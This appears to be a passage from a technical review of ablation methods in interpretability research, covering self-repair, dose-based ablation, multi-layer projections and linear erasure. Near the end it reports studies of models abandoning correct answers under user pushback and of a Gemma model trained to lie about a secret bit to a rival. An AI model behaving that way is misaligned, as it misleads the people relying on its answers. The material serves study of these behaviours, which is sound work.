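where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02 after the removal. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has restored 38% of the loss. At a ratio of 1.05 the fall would be only 0.025, and at 1.06 the logit would rise by 0.07.

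Rushing and Nanda looked at one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they set it to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as a rough guide.

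Rescaling matters more when studying uncertainty. Apart from constant terms, it multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, a 10% increase in scale would widen a gap of 1.45 between the "positive" and "negative" logits to 1.595 and lower the entropy from about 0.70 bits to 0.65.

A common precaution is to hold the normalization factor, S, at its original value during the ablation. In an uncertainty experiment, this can remove part of the mechanism being tested. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which change the entropy of the output by changing S. Ablating the top three lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the model's prediction loss by only 0.1%. Running the experiment both with and without a fixed S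 would show how much of any change in entropy comes from changes in S.

At layer 23 of Pythia-410M, only rescaling could compensate for the ablation. The ratio there was probably very close to 1, because ablating one direction removes much less of the residual stream than ablating a whole head.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda also found single neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. They thought self-repair as a whole was too noisy to have a single explanation.

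*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate were already responding to the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that ablation only makes this response visible. An ordinary ablation can't test this idea because it compares just two conditions, and a rise between them could come from either a backup switching on or a component responding in proportion to the signal.

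They therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

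If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the average of the two and Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m = 3, Δ = −4 and a(λ) = 3 + 2λ. A dose of +1 gives 5, the intact value. A dose of 0 gives 3, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 gives 1, the value from the false partner.

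At each dose they measured the contribution of a direction in a later part of the model. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had given the core the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the verdict margin this erased. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the direction's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the signal. A direction is a relay, which passes the signal on, if γ is positive, and a counterweight, which opposes it, if γ is negative.

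One neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model behaves as a counterweight. Its fitted line, averaged over true and false statements, is roughly E(λ) = −0.22 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the margin by about 0.95 logits in the intact model and by only 0.22 when the core is neutral, but raises it by 0.51 when the core is fully swapped. A researcher who saw only the intact and fully swapped results could conclude that the neuron had taken over the core's role.

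The researchers examined 81 later directions, chosen because they write words related to truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Another 6 narrowly missed the cutoff. The high proportion of counterweights may not hold for directions chosen another way.

They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½. At the new doses, the lines had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a graded response, since a backup with a sharp switch would usually produce a flat response and then a jump. It doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, because a slightly curved line fitted the new points better and the response levelled off beyond a full swap.

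The size of γ also tended to be larger where the core's output aligned with a later direction's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The researchers could calculate this alignment before running any prompt, which supports their view that the connection exists in the intact model. The alignment did not predict whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay.

### Why zero and mean ablation are uncontrolled

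Setting an activation to a fixed value v also gives a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. In the example with activations of 5 and 1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full swap. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, a stronger signal than in the intact model. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, because it has the same value on both, but the ablation has pushed the rest of the model in opposite directions on the two prompts.

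Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, provided the mean is taken over equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still be far from neutral on a single pair. Suppose the mean activation is 3.2 and a pair has activations of 3.6 and 3.4. The pair's midpoint is 3.5 and its gap is 0.2, so replacing 3.6 with 3.2 gives a dose of −3. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the largest dose from mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. If the replacement comes from a randomly chosen statement, the dose is near +1 when that statement belongs to the same class as the original and near −1 when it doesn't, so about half of such ablations remove almost nothing.

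These differences could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because the same counterweight would respond more strongly to some prompts than to others. They also matter for the Pythia-410M experiment. Setting v·u to zero gives every prompt the same coordinate, but zero isn't necessarily midway between the values for certain and uncertain prompts, so the cut may have shifted the model towards one or the other as well as removing the difference between them.

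### How far the dose account reaches

Ahmad and colleagues checked three neurons for rescaling by normalization and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found earlier. The two figures measure different things. The lower one comes from swaps, which replace an activation with a value from another prompt, or an exaggerated version of that value, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Deletion usually does, and Ahmad and colleagues still recommend a control with fixed normalization for deletion experiments. Directional ablation is a deletion, so the low figure is little evidence that rescaling has a small effect there.

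Most of their evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, in models small by current standards. They also tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a standard name-completion task. The prompt names two people and then repeats one name as the giver of some object, and the model has to supply the other name as the recipient. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results don't rule out true backups, which would have a slope near zero in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

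*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined the best-known candidates for such backups in the same model and task. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and earlier work had identified eight backups for them. Removing the three heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57.

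The backups were already contributing in the intact model, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. Both findings fit a graded response with a negative slope, and they show that a "counterweight" in Ahmad and colleagues' sense need not start out opposing the right answer. Removing three heads is a coarse test, though, and individual backups could still switch on at different points.

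Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component on the intact model, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, and ranks candidates by the increase. It separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the main heads.

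### Checking a null result for compensation

Pythia-410M can compensate almost completely on at least one task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave Pythia models the same name-completion task and removed heads that retrieve the right name. They split the resulting harm to the name's lead into four parts:

harm = D − R − B − N

D is the removed direct contribution. R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model already predicts. B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. R, B and N can each be negative and add to the harm.

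In Pythia-410M, the removed retrieval heads had contributed about 0.80 logits, yet the right name's lead rose by 0.07 after the ablation. Judging by the output alone, one would have concluded that these heads did nothing. But when the researchers repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads and two copy-suppression heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by 0.73. The 12-billion-parameter model compensated much less, losing 0.58 logits after the removal of heads that had contributed 0.85. Compensation can therefore hide much more of an ablation's effect in one model than in another of the same family.

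Agarwal and colleagues could apply the same method to the entropy axis, since neither of their two measures shows whether later components responded. They would first measure D, which here is how much the removed coordinate adds directly to the difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits on each prompt. This difference is a better target than entropy because, with the normalization fixed, it is the sum of the separate components' contributions.

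At layer 23, a D near zero would mean that there was little to compensate for. At layer 12, it would be weaker evidence of this, because the signal could affect the output mainly through later layers. A researcher would also need to measure the coordinate along the axis in the residual stream after each later layer, with and without the ablation, to see whether any of those layers restores it.

If D is substantial and calibration still doesn't change, the next step is to record the normalization factor S and each later head's and MLP's contribution to the logit difference, before and after the ablation. Compensation should appear as changes in these contributions that offset the loss. Large changes in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so it helps to examine each contribution as well as the sum.

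To test whether those changes protected the behaviour, the researcher can hold the responding components at their original outputs and repeat the ablation. If calibration then gets worse, and holding unresponsive components fixed instead has no such effect, compensation was hiding the ablated component's contribution. The researcher should treat the size of the harm with some caution, because holding components fixed also creates a combination of activations that the model would not normally produce. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, holding components fixed raised the harm to 1.77 logits, twice the 0.89 that Gupta and colleagues had removed.

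Changing the coordinate in steps would help to distinguish a backup from a counterweight. The researcher could pair prompts that have the same words and number of examples, with labels that fit the words' meanings in one prompt and conflict with them in the other. The researcher could then move the coordinate in steps from its original value, through the midpoint, to its value in the paired prompt. If a later component's contribution changed linearly with the coordinate, that would suggest a counterweight that was already responding to the signal. A sudden jump would suggest a backup.

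None of these measurements would reveal a standing copy, because it writes the same amount before and after the cut. Kumaran and colleagues suggest redundancy of this general kind as one reason why mean ablation only partly disrupted Gemma's stated confidence. They also use it to explain why patching a single position worked in Magistral while ablating it had little effect. Removing standing copies together tests for them directly, as in the two-layer example.

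## Removing a direction at several layers or at every layer

Agarwal and colleagues removed Pythia-410M's entropy axis at layer 12 in one run and at layer 23 in another. Each run left the other layer intact, so neither could show whether the two layers held duplicate signals. A multi-layer ablation can show this because it removes the direction at several chosen layers in the same forward pass. An all-layer projection removes the direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream, so no component can read it at any depth.

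### What each design leaves in the stream

Suppose each of a model's four layers adds 1 to the residual stream's coordinate along a direction u, whatever input the layer gets. The table shows the coordinate after each layer.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cut the stream after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the stream after layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
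| Cut the stream after layers 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove only what layers 2 and 3 write | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the stream after every layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a direction after one layer removes only what has built up so far, and later layers can write it again. Removing it after both layers 2 and 3 gives the same final value as removing it after layer 3 alone. The extra removal only changes layer 3's input, from 2 to 0. If a researcher instead removes only what layers 2 and 3 write, layer 1's contribution stays in the residual stream. The Pythia ablations were of this kind because they edited value vectors.

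Removing a direction after every layer keeps the final activation's coordinate along it at zero. In most transformers, though, a layer's attention block can still write to the direction, and the MLP can read it before the next removal. Researchers usually prevent this by also removing the direction between attention and the MLP. This extra step is unnecessary in Pythia, where the two run in parallel.

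An all-layer projection is equivalent to a permanent edit of the model's weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the proof. Let x be the stream before some component writes to it, t the input to that component's output matrix W, and u a unit vector. The component adds Wt, and the cut then removes the part along u:

x′ = (x + Wt) − u(u·(x + Wt))

If earlier cuts have already made u·x zero, this simplifies to

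x′ = x + (W − uuᵀW)t

which is what the model would compute without any cut if its output matrix were W − uuᵀW. The embedding is the first thing written to the stream, so editing it makes u·x zero at the start, and every later edited matrix keeps it there. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices to edit: the token embedding, the positional embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Any bias vector that these blocks add needs the same treatment.

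The equivalence fails when only some layers are changed. Editing the weights of layers 2 and 3 gives the fifth row of the table, while cutting the direction from the stream at those layers gives the fourth. The equivalence also requires cutting the direction at every token position, so later tokens can't pick it up from earlier ones, as they could in the Pythia experiments. Any information about uncertainty that the model holds along other directions remains.

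### One direction for all layers, or one for each

An all-layer projection normally uses a single direction, fitted at one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction at layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers. The rate of the behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test set and from 23 to 5 in the other, whereas removing a random direction barely changed it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) used an axis for how positive or negative a text is, built at layer 23 of Qwen3-8B. Projecting it out at every layer lowered accuracy on a standard sentiment test by 37.2 percentage points, and random directions did not cause a similar drop.

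A shared direction works well only if the model represents the signal in roughly the same way at every layer. If the signal at layer 10 has length 1 and lies at 60 degrees to the direction fitted at layer 40, removing that direction leaves a signal of length 0.87, and components at layer 10 can work almost as before. *Nine Emotion Centroids* suggests that the effect in Qwen3-8B was so large because the axis is concentrated in the last few layers, so the model has no earlier copy to use instead. But the projection also removed the axis at the earlier layers, so an earlier copy could have survived only if it pointed in a different direction.

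The alternative is to fit a separate direction at each layer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used this design to study how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question ("Is chess a sport?") shifts its answer to another about the same thing ("Is chess a game?"). The direction at each layer was the average difference between the activations at a first answer of "Yes" and those at a first answer of "No".

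Armstrong chose which layers to ablate by adding this difference to a run with the answer "No", one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the effect on the second answer it reproduced. It reproduced the whole effect at early layers and little or none at late ones, because the information had already reached later tokens. The ablation covered the layers over which this share fell from at least 90% to at most 10%. Replacing the coordinate with its average value at all of these layers left between −3% and 15% of the effect in 19 instruction-tuned models, compared with 75% to 106% for a random direction.

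Removing a separate direction at each layer accounts for a signal whose form changes with depth, but it removes more in total than the number of directions at any one layer suggests. An early layer's signal stays in the residual stream, so it loses a component at each later layer where a direction is removed. Removing ten different directions across ten layers could therefore remove up to ten dimensions of that signal. A control that removes the same random direction at all ten layers would be a much smaller intervention.

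### The five-layer cut in Pythia-410M

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the entropy axis at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in one forward pass. They estimated a separate axis at each layer and again edited the value vectors. The correlation between the axis coordinate and predictive entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07. Calibration changed by less than 1%, measured by either the average error or the correlation with the Bayesian posterior. Removing random axes at the same five layers improved calibration.

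The fall in correlation is again a consequence of the edit. The calibration result makes it much less likely that removing the axis at layer 12 alone did no harm only because the entropy axes at the other four layers held copies. If that were the reason, removing all five should have done harm.

The researchers conclude that the result rules out both single-axis and multi-axis bottlenecks. It counts against a bottleneck that runs through these five coordinates, but "multi-axis" usually means several directions at the same site, and they removed only one direction per layer. Each layer's value space in Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so 1,023 remained at each site.

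The cut also changed the output of only five attention blocks, out of 49 components that write to Pythia's residual stream (the embedding, 24 attention blocks and 24 MLPs). Each block has its own output matrix, so the five axes probably correspond to five different directions in the stream, and the cut did not keep any of them at zero. If layers 0 to 7 had already summarized the evidence, every later layer could still have read that summary. An all-layer projection would be a much stricter test, but it would first require finding a direction for entropy in the residual stream.

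The researchers treat the improvement from the random cut as further evidence that the entropy axis is unimportant, but it also changes the baseline for judging the entropy cut. Suppose the random cut lowered the error by 3% and the entropy cut left it unchanged. The entropy cut would then have raised the error by about 3% relative to its control. Distinguishing such an effect from chance would require cutting many random axes to measure how much calibration varies between them.

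The paper also describes its evidence inconsistently. The methods section describes a five-layer ablation and the analysis reports its result, but the limitations section calls the findings correlational and says the researchers did not intervene on the geometry to test whether it is necessary. Another passage leaves multi-layer ablations to future work. Two different versions of the paper contain both the five-layer result and the statement that the findings are correlational, so comparing versions does not resolve the conflict. The researchers most likely added the experiment late and did not revise the older passages. The evidence supports the cautious passages better than the claim to have ruled out every bottleneck.

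A different intervention on a larger model gave a similar null result. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sorted activations from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into 20 groups by predictive entropy and averaged each group. It then steered the model towards each average across layers 4 to 20, which hardly changed output entropy. Steering towards averages of activations grouped by surprise changed output entropy by roughly the intended amount, where surprise is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the token that actually appeared.

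The surprise result makes this null result more convincing than Pythia's, because it shows that this kind of intervention can change output entropy when it has the right target. But the entropy test used only 16 contexts, and the model has 80 layers, so later layers could have restored or recomputed the signal. Because it was a steering test, it also doesn't show whether the model needs the signal.

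### How to measure what layers do together

The simplest measure of whether two cuts depend on each other is their interaction:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Here, effect(A) is the change in behaviour after removing the direction at site A alone, and effect(A and B) is the change after removing it at both sites in the same run. The table gives three invented examples in which the effect is the increase in calibration error, in bits.

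| Cut A | Cut B | Both cuts | Interaction | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | +0.20 | Each site can largely do the other's work |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 | The sites contribute separately |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.09 | One site mostly passes on what the other wrote |

A negative interaction can also occur because the first removal already made calibration nearly as bad as it could get. If the interaction is positive, we still can't tell whether the model already had other copies of the information or compensated after the removal (self-repair).

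*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used tests of gender bias in GPT-2 Small to compare the joint effect of two attention heads, or two MLP layers, with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was much larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others, so adding up the results of single-component experiments would have given the wrong joint effect for many pairs.

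The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the logit of one of two answers exceeds the other's by 4, and two cuts each lower that lead by 2 and together lower it by 4. The interaction is then zero on the logit scale. But the leading answer's probability is 0.98 with no cut, 0.88 after either cut and 0.50 after both. The separate losses are 0.10 each and the joint loss is 0.48, so the interaction is 0.28 on the probability scale. Yan and colleagues define their bias measure as a ratio of probabilities, so some of the interactions they found may come from the measure. Entropy is also a nonlinear function of the logits, so an experiment on uncertainty should report the interaction on the logit scale too.

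Pythia's 24 layers have over 16 million possible subsets, but the five layers in the multi-layer cut have only 31. Agarwal and colleagues tested three of those 31, cutting layer 12 alone, layer 23 alone and all five together. Testing the other 28 would take little compute in such a small model, and would show whether harm from one cut was cancelling an improvement from another. The random cuts suggest that improvements do occur.

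When testing every subset would take too much compute, a researcher can remove the direction from nested sets of layers, adding one layer at a time, such as layer 23, then layers 20 and 23, then layers 16, 20 and 23. A steady rise in harm suggests that the layers contribute separately. If removal has no effect until the last layer is added, the layers added before it may have been redundant.

If three layers hold copies of the signal and any one copy is enough, the harm appears only when the third copy is removed, whichever layer that is, so the last layer cut shouldn't be credited with the whole effect. Adding the layers in the opposite order reveals this, because the jump then comes at a different layer. When the cuts are made to the residual stream, the order also helps show where the model reads the signal. Once layer 20 is cut, adding a cut at layer 16 can matter only through components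 that read the stream between the two.

Ablating nested sets of layers could also test whether redundancy across layers explains why Kumaran and colleagues found only partial disruption when they ablated Gemma's activations one layer at a time. The disruption at the line break after the answer peaked at layer 25, but information from earlier layers at that position could already have reached later tokens by then. If so, ablating those earlier layers as well should increase the disruption. Ablating them would add little if the signal also travels through other positions.

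### The capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used an all-layer projection to study capitulation, which is when a model gives up a correct answer because a user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same 568 factual questions. After each answer, the user objected by simply doubting the answer, citing an authority, expressing distress or appealing to other people's opinions. They counted a flip when a model that had been right then committed to a wrong answer.

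To find a direction, they took questions on which a model had changed its answer under some kinds of pushback and kept it under others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model kept its answer from the average when it changed its answer, then averaged these differences across questions.

Before collecting data, they decided that a direction had to separate flips from holds on held-out questions with an AUROC of at least 0.70 and beat a threshold from shuffled labels. They also checked that the same procedure could find a direction that ought to exist, one for whether the prompt contained pushback, and it did so perfectly in every model. The capitulation direction met both requirements only in the three largest models.

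They then removed the direction at the start, middle and end of every layer and repeated the conversations on held-out questions. They compared only questions that a model had answered correctly both with and without the removal, because the removal also affected the models' initial answers.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Flip rate without the cut | Change, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
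| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Fail | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Pass | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Pass | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, preventing every layer from writing along the direction removed only about 27% of the flips, so most capitulation in this model does not require it. The researchers also conclude that directions affect behaviour only when they pass the gate comfortably. This is plausible, but it rests on three models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-14B, also passed the gate, but they postponed its ablation to save money.

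The rejected direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B is a weak negative control. Its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the effect found in the 7B model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the interval widths imply that the standard error of this difference is about as large. The control also comes from a different model, so it cannot show what removing an arbitrary direction from Qwen2.5-7B would do. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a more useful test. The Llama result is a more convincing null result because its interval excludes an effect as large as Qwen2.5-7B's.

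Pythia's entropy axis would probably have failed a 0.70 AUROC threshold like this one. If the coordinate along the axis and predictive entropy are roughly normally distributed, their correlation of 0.27 to 0.32 implies an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 for telling prompts with above-median entropy from the rest. The threshold has no special status outside this study, but a direction that predicts a quantity this poorly is an unpromising target for ablation.

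Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five measurement hazards, two of which involve numerical precision and software. Lowering the precision of the arithmetic from 32 to 16 bits changed about one outcome label in ten, which is more than the effect they were trying to measure. The software they used to edit activations also sent Llama-3.1-8B into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software. The loops were equally common whether or not the direction was removed, so they do not obviously bias the comparison, but the model was not behaving normally. Writing the projection into the weights would let both the edited and the original model run in the ordinary software.

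The choice of outcome and wording can also distort results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting withdrawn answers as switches to a wrong answer reversed a comparison between two kinds of pushback. Some paraphrases provoked replies to the framing of the objection, such as statements that the model has no friends to disagree with it, and these replies made up between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals. Counting a refusal to give a number as low confidence could cause a similar error in an experiment on stated confidence.

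The last hazard is a poorly suited statistical threshold. The researchers reused one designed for about thirty layers to search hundreds of attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head had an AUROC of 0.840, which passed a threshold of 0.821 that allowed for the size of the search. It failed its individual threshold of 0.924 because the mean and standard deviation summarized its shuffled scores poorly.

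### What a broader cut costs

Removing a direction at more layers makes a null result more informative, because fewer routes remain for the uncertainty signal. But any change in behavior is harder to attribute to uncertainty specifically, because the intervention also removes whatever else the model represents along that direction, at every layer and token where it is applied.

In Armstrong's experiments, removing the answer direction from Gemma-2-27B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1,440%. Most of the rise came from removing the direction at the first token, where many attention heads place a large share of their attention regardless of what the token is. Leaving that token alone reduced the rise to 10%. With the first token left alone, removing the direction still eliminated at least 86% of the effect in all 19 instruction-tuned models, and perplexity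 rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of them. In three of the models, however, it also changed the answers to more than a tenth of the questions when they were asked on their own.

General damage is a problem for experiments on uncertainty because it can change how uncertain a model is. A model that can no longer process the prompt properly will often spread its probability more evenly, so its predictive entropy will stop falling as the evidence grows. Removing an uncertainty signal could have the same effect. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to show that the model still identified the labels in the prompt and predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

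Removing the entropy axis at every layer may be especially damaging. Armstrong found that, without the exception for the first token, the damage was greatest in models whose answer direction lay close to the leading principal component of ordinary text. Pythia's entropy axis is also a leading principal component, although it came from different activations and prompts, so the comparison is loose. Still, removing it at every layer could well damage calibration for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

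## Removing several directions at once

Even the five-layer ablation in Pythia-410M removed only one direction at each site, so information about uncertainty may have survived in the other dimensions. Multi-axis ablation removes several directions at the same site, and a new probe trained afterwards tests whether the information was removed too.

### Projecting out a subspace

To remove k directions, a researcher makes them the columns of a matrix U and computes

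h′ = h − UUᵀh

Uᵀh contains h's k coordinates along those directions, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector to subtract from h. The columns of U must be orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length one.

Suppose an activation has three entries and carries an uncertainty signal s, which is +1 on uncertain prompts and −1 on certain ones, along with an unrelated quantity t. The model writes s along two correlated directions, u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so

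h = su₁ + su₂ + (0, 0, t) = (1.6s, 0.8s, t)

A researcher who has found only u₁ removes it and gets (0, 0.8s, t). A new probe can still read s perfectly from the second entry.

Removing u₂ next with the single-direction formula gives (−0.384s, 0.288s, t). This still contains s, and some of it is back along u₁, because the two directions are not perpendicular. To remove s completely, the researcher first has to replace u₂ with its component perpendicular to u₁, which is (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as the columns of U, the result is (0, 0, t), which no longer contains s.

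### Finding the directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each new classifier uses directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, so INLP automatically makes the correction in the example above. For a continuous quantity such as predictive entropy, a linear regression can replace the classifier.

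In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing that property from its activations with INLP, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much its performance fell.

INLP can need dozens of rounds because each round usually removes only part of the difference between the classes' average activations. It removes the direction of the classifier's weights, which best separates the classes given the noise and usually differs from the direction between the averages. In the example, the averages for uncertain and certain prompts differ along (2, 1, 0), and removing that direction would have eliminated s in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this method, called mean projection, on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds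 of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that achieves the same result. If μ is the average activation, the formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The method first subtracts the average activation from h. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with the property, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the method subtracts what remains from the original h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a property with two values, this removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates.

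For such a property, LEACE calculates how much to remove along the direction that a standard linear probe would read, then subtracts that amount along the direction in which the averages differ. Projection with UUᵀ uses the same directions for both steps. LEACE also leaves the average activation unchanged, whereas projection sets the coordinates along those directions to zero, even if their usual values are far from zero.

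Sparse autoencoders find directions without using labels. Researchers train a small network to approximate each activation as a sum of features, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where the directions dᵢ come from a fixed dictionary of thousands and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any one activation. They then subtract the terms for the features that seem related to the signal. Unlike a projection, this leaves anything else that lies along dᵢ in place. The signal may also remain in features they did not pick or in the part of the activation that the sum misses.

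### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. With a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

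Nonlinear information can survive the removal of several directions. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

This gap matters a great deal for entropy. Take the word-labelling task from the Pythia experiment, and let d be the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one. Suppose d is 0 on uncertain prompts, and on confident prompts it is +1.45 half the time and −1.45 the other half. Then d averages 0 on both kinds of prompt, so linear erasure of entropy need not change d. But the size of d, whatever its sign, determines the entropy over the two labels. An experimenter could therefore erase entropy perfectly by the linear standard, even just before the output, and the model's predictive entropy would still vary with the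 evidence.

A linear score can also remain informative after the averages match, because equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*). For instance, if a score is always 0 when the model is certain, and when the model is uncertain it is +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9.

The guarantee also applies to the whole set of prompts, not to each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a dataset where a classifier cannot recover gender overall but can among nurses. Similarly, a classifier might fail to recover uncertainty across all prompts but succeed on those with eight examples.

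### Rank sweeps

A rank sweep measures how many directions a researcher has to remove before the information is gone. The researcher removes one direction, then two, four, eight and so on. After each removal, they train a new probe on the edited activations, compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels, and measure the model's behaviour. Unchanged behaviour is informative only at ranks where the new probe fails.

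Jayabahu ran a sweep of this kind on the Gemma-2-9B model trained to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The table gives the fresh probe's AUROC for the bit.

| Directions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model told allies the truth on at least 99.8% of trials throughout the sweep. The result after the first removal is no evidence about whether the model used the bit, because the bit was still perfectly readable, as nesting depth was in Jiang's transformer.

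No cut removed the bit completely, even at layer 32. Every value in the table is above about 0.58, the threshold set by probes trained on shuffled labels. That threshold is above 0.5 partly because Jayabahu counted every AUROC in whichever direction was more favourable and took the 95th percentile. Because the bit was never fully removed, Jayabahu calls the behavioural result uninterpretable rather than negative. Swapping in the whole activation from another run did change the answers, so the model was using something at this site.

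It is odd that the probes do better after eight directions are removed than after four. If the eight include the earlier four, removing the extra directions cannot add information, so the best possible linear probe cannot improve. Fitted probes can still improve because each had only 420 training examples for activations with 3,584 entries, and removing more directions may make the remaining information easier to find.

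The number of examples also affects which directions are removed. With fewer examples than dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any labelling, so the direction it finds may have little to do with the property. Jayabahu found that removing two directions fitted this way left the bit readable at 0.727, compared with 0.600 when they were fitted on 4,000 examples. LEACE or mean projection would have equalized the two averages with a single direction, but only on the examples used to fit it. Either method would need enough examples for the result to carry over to new prompts.

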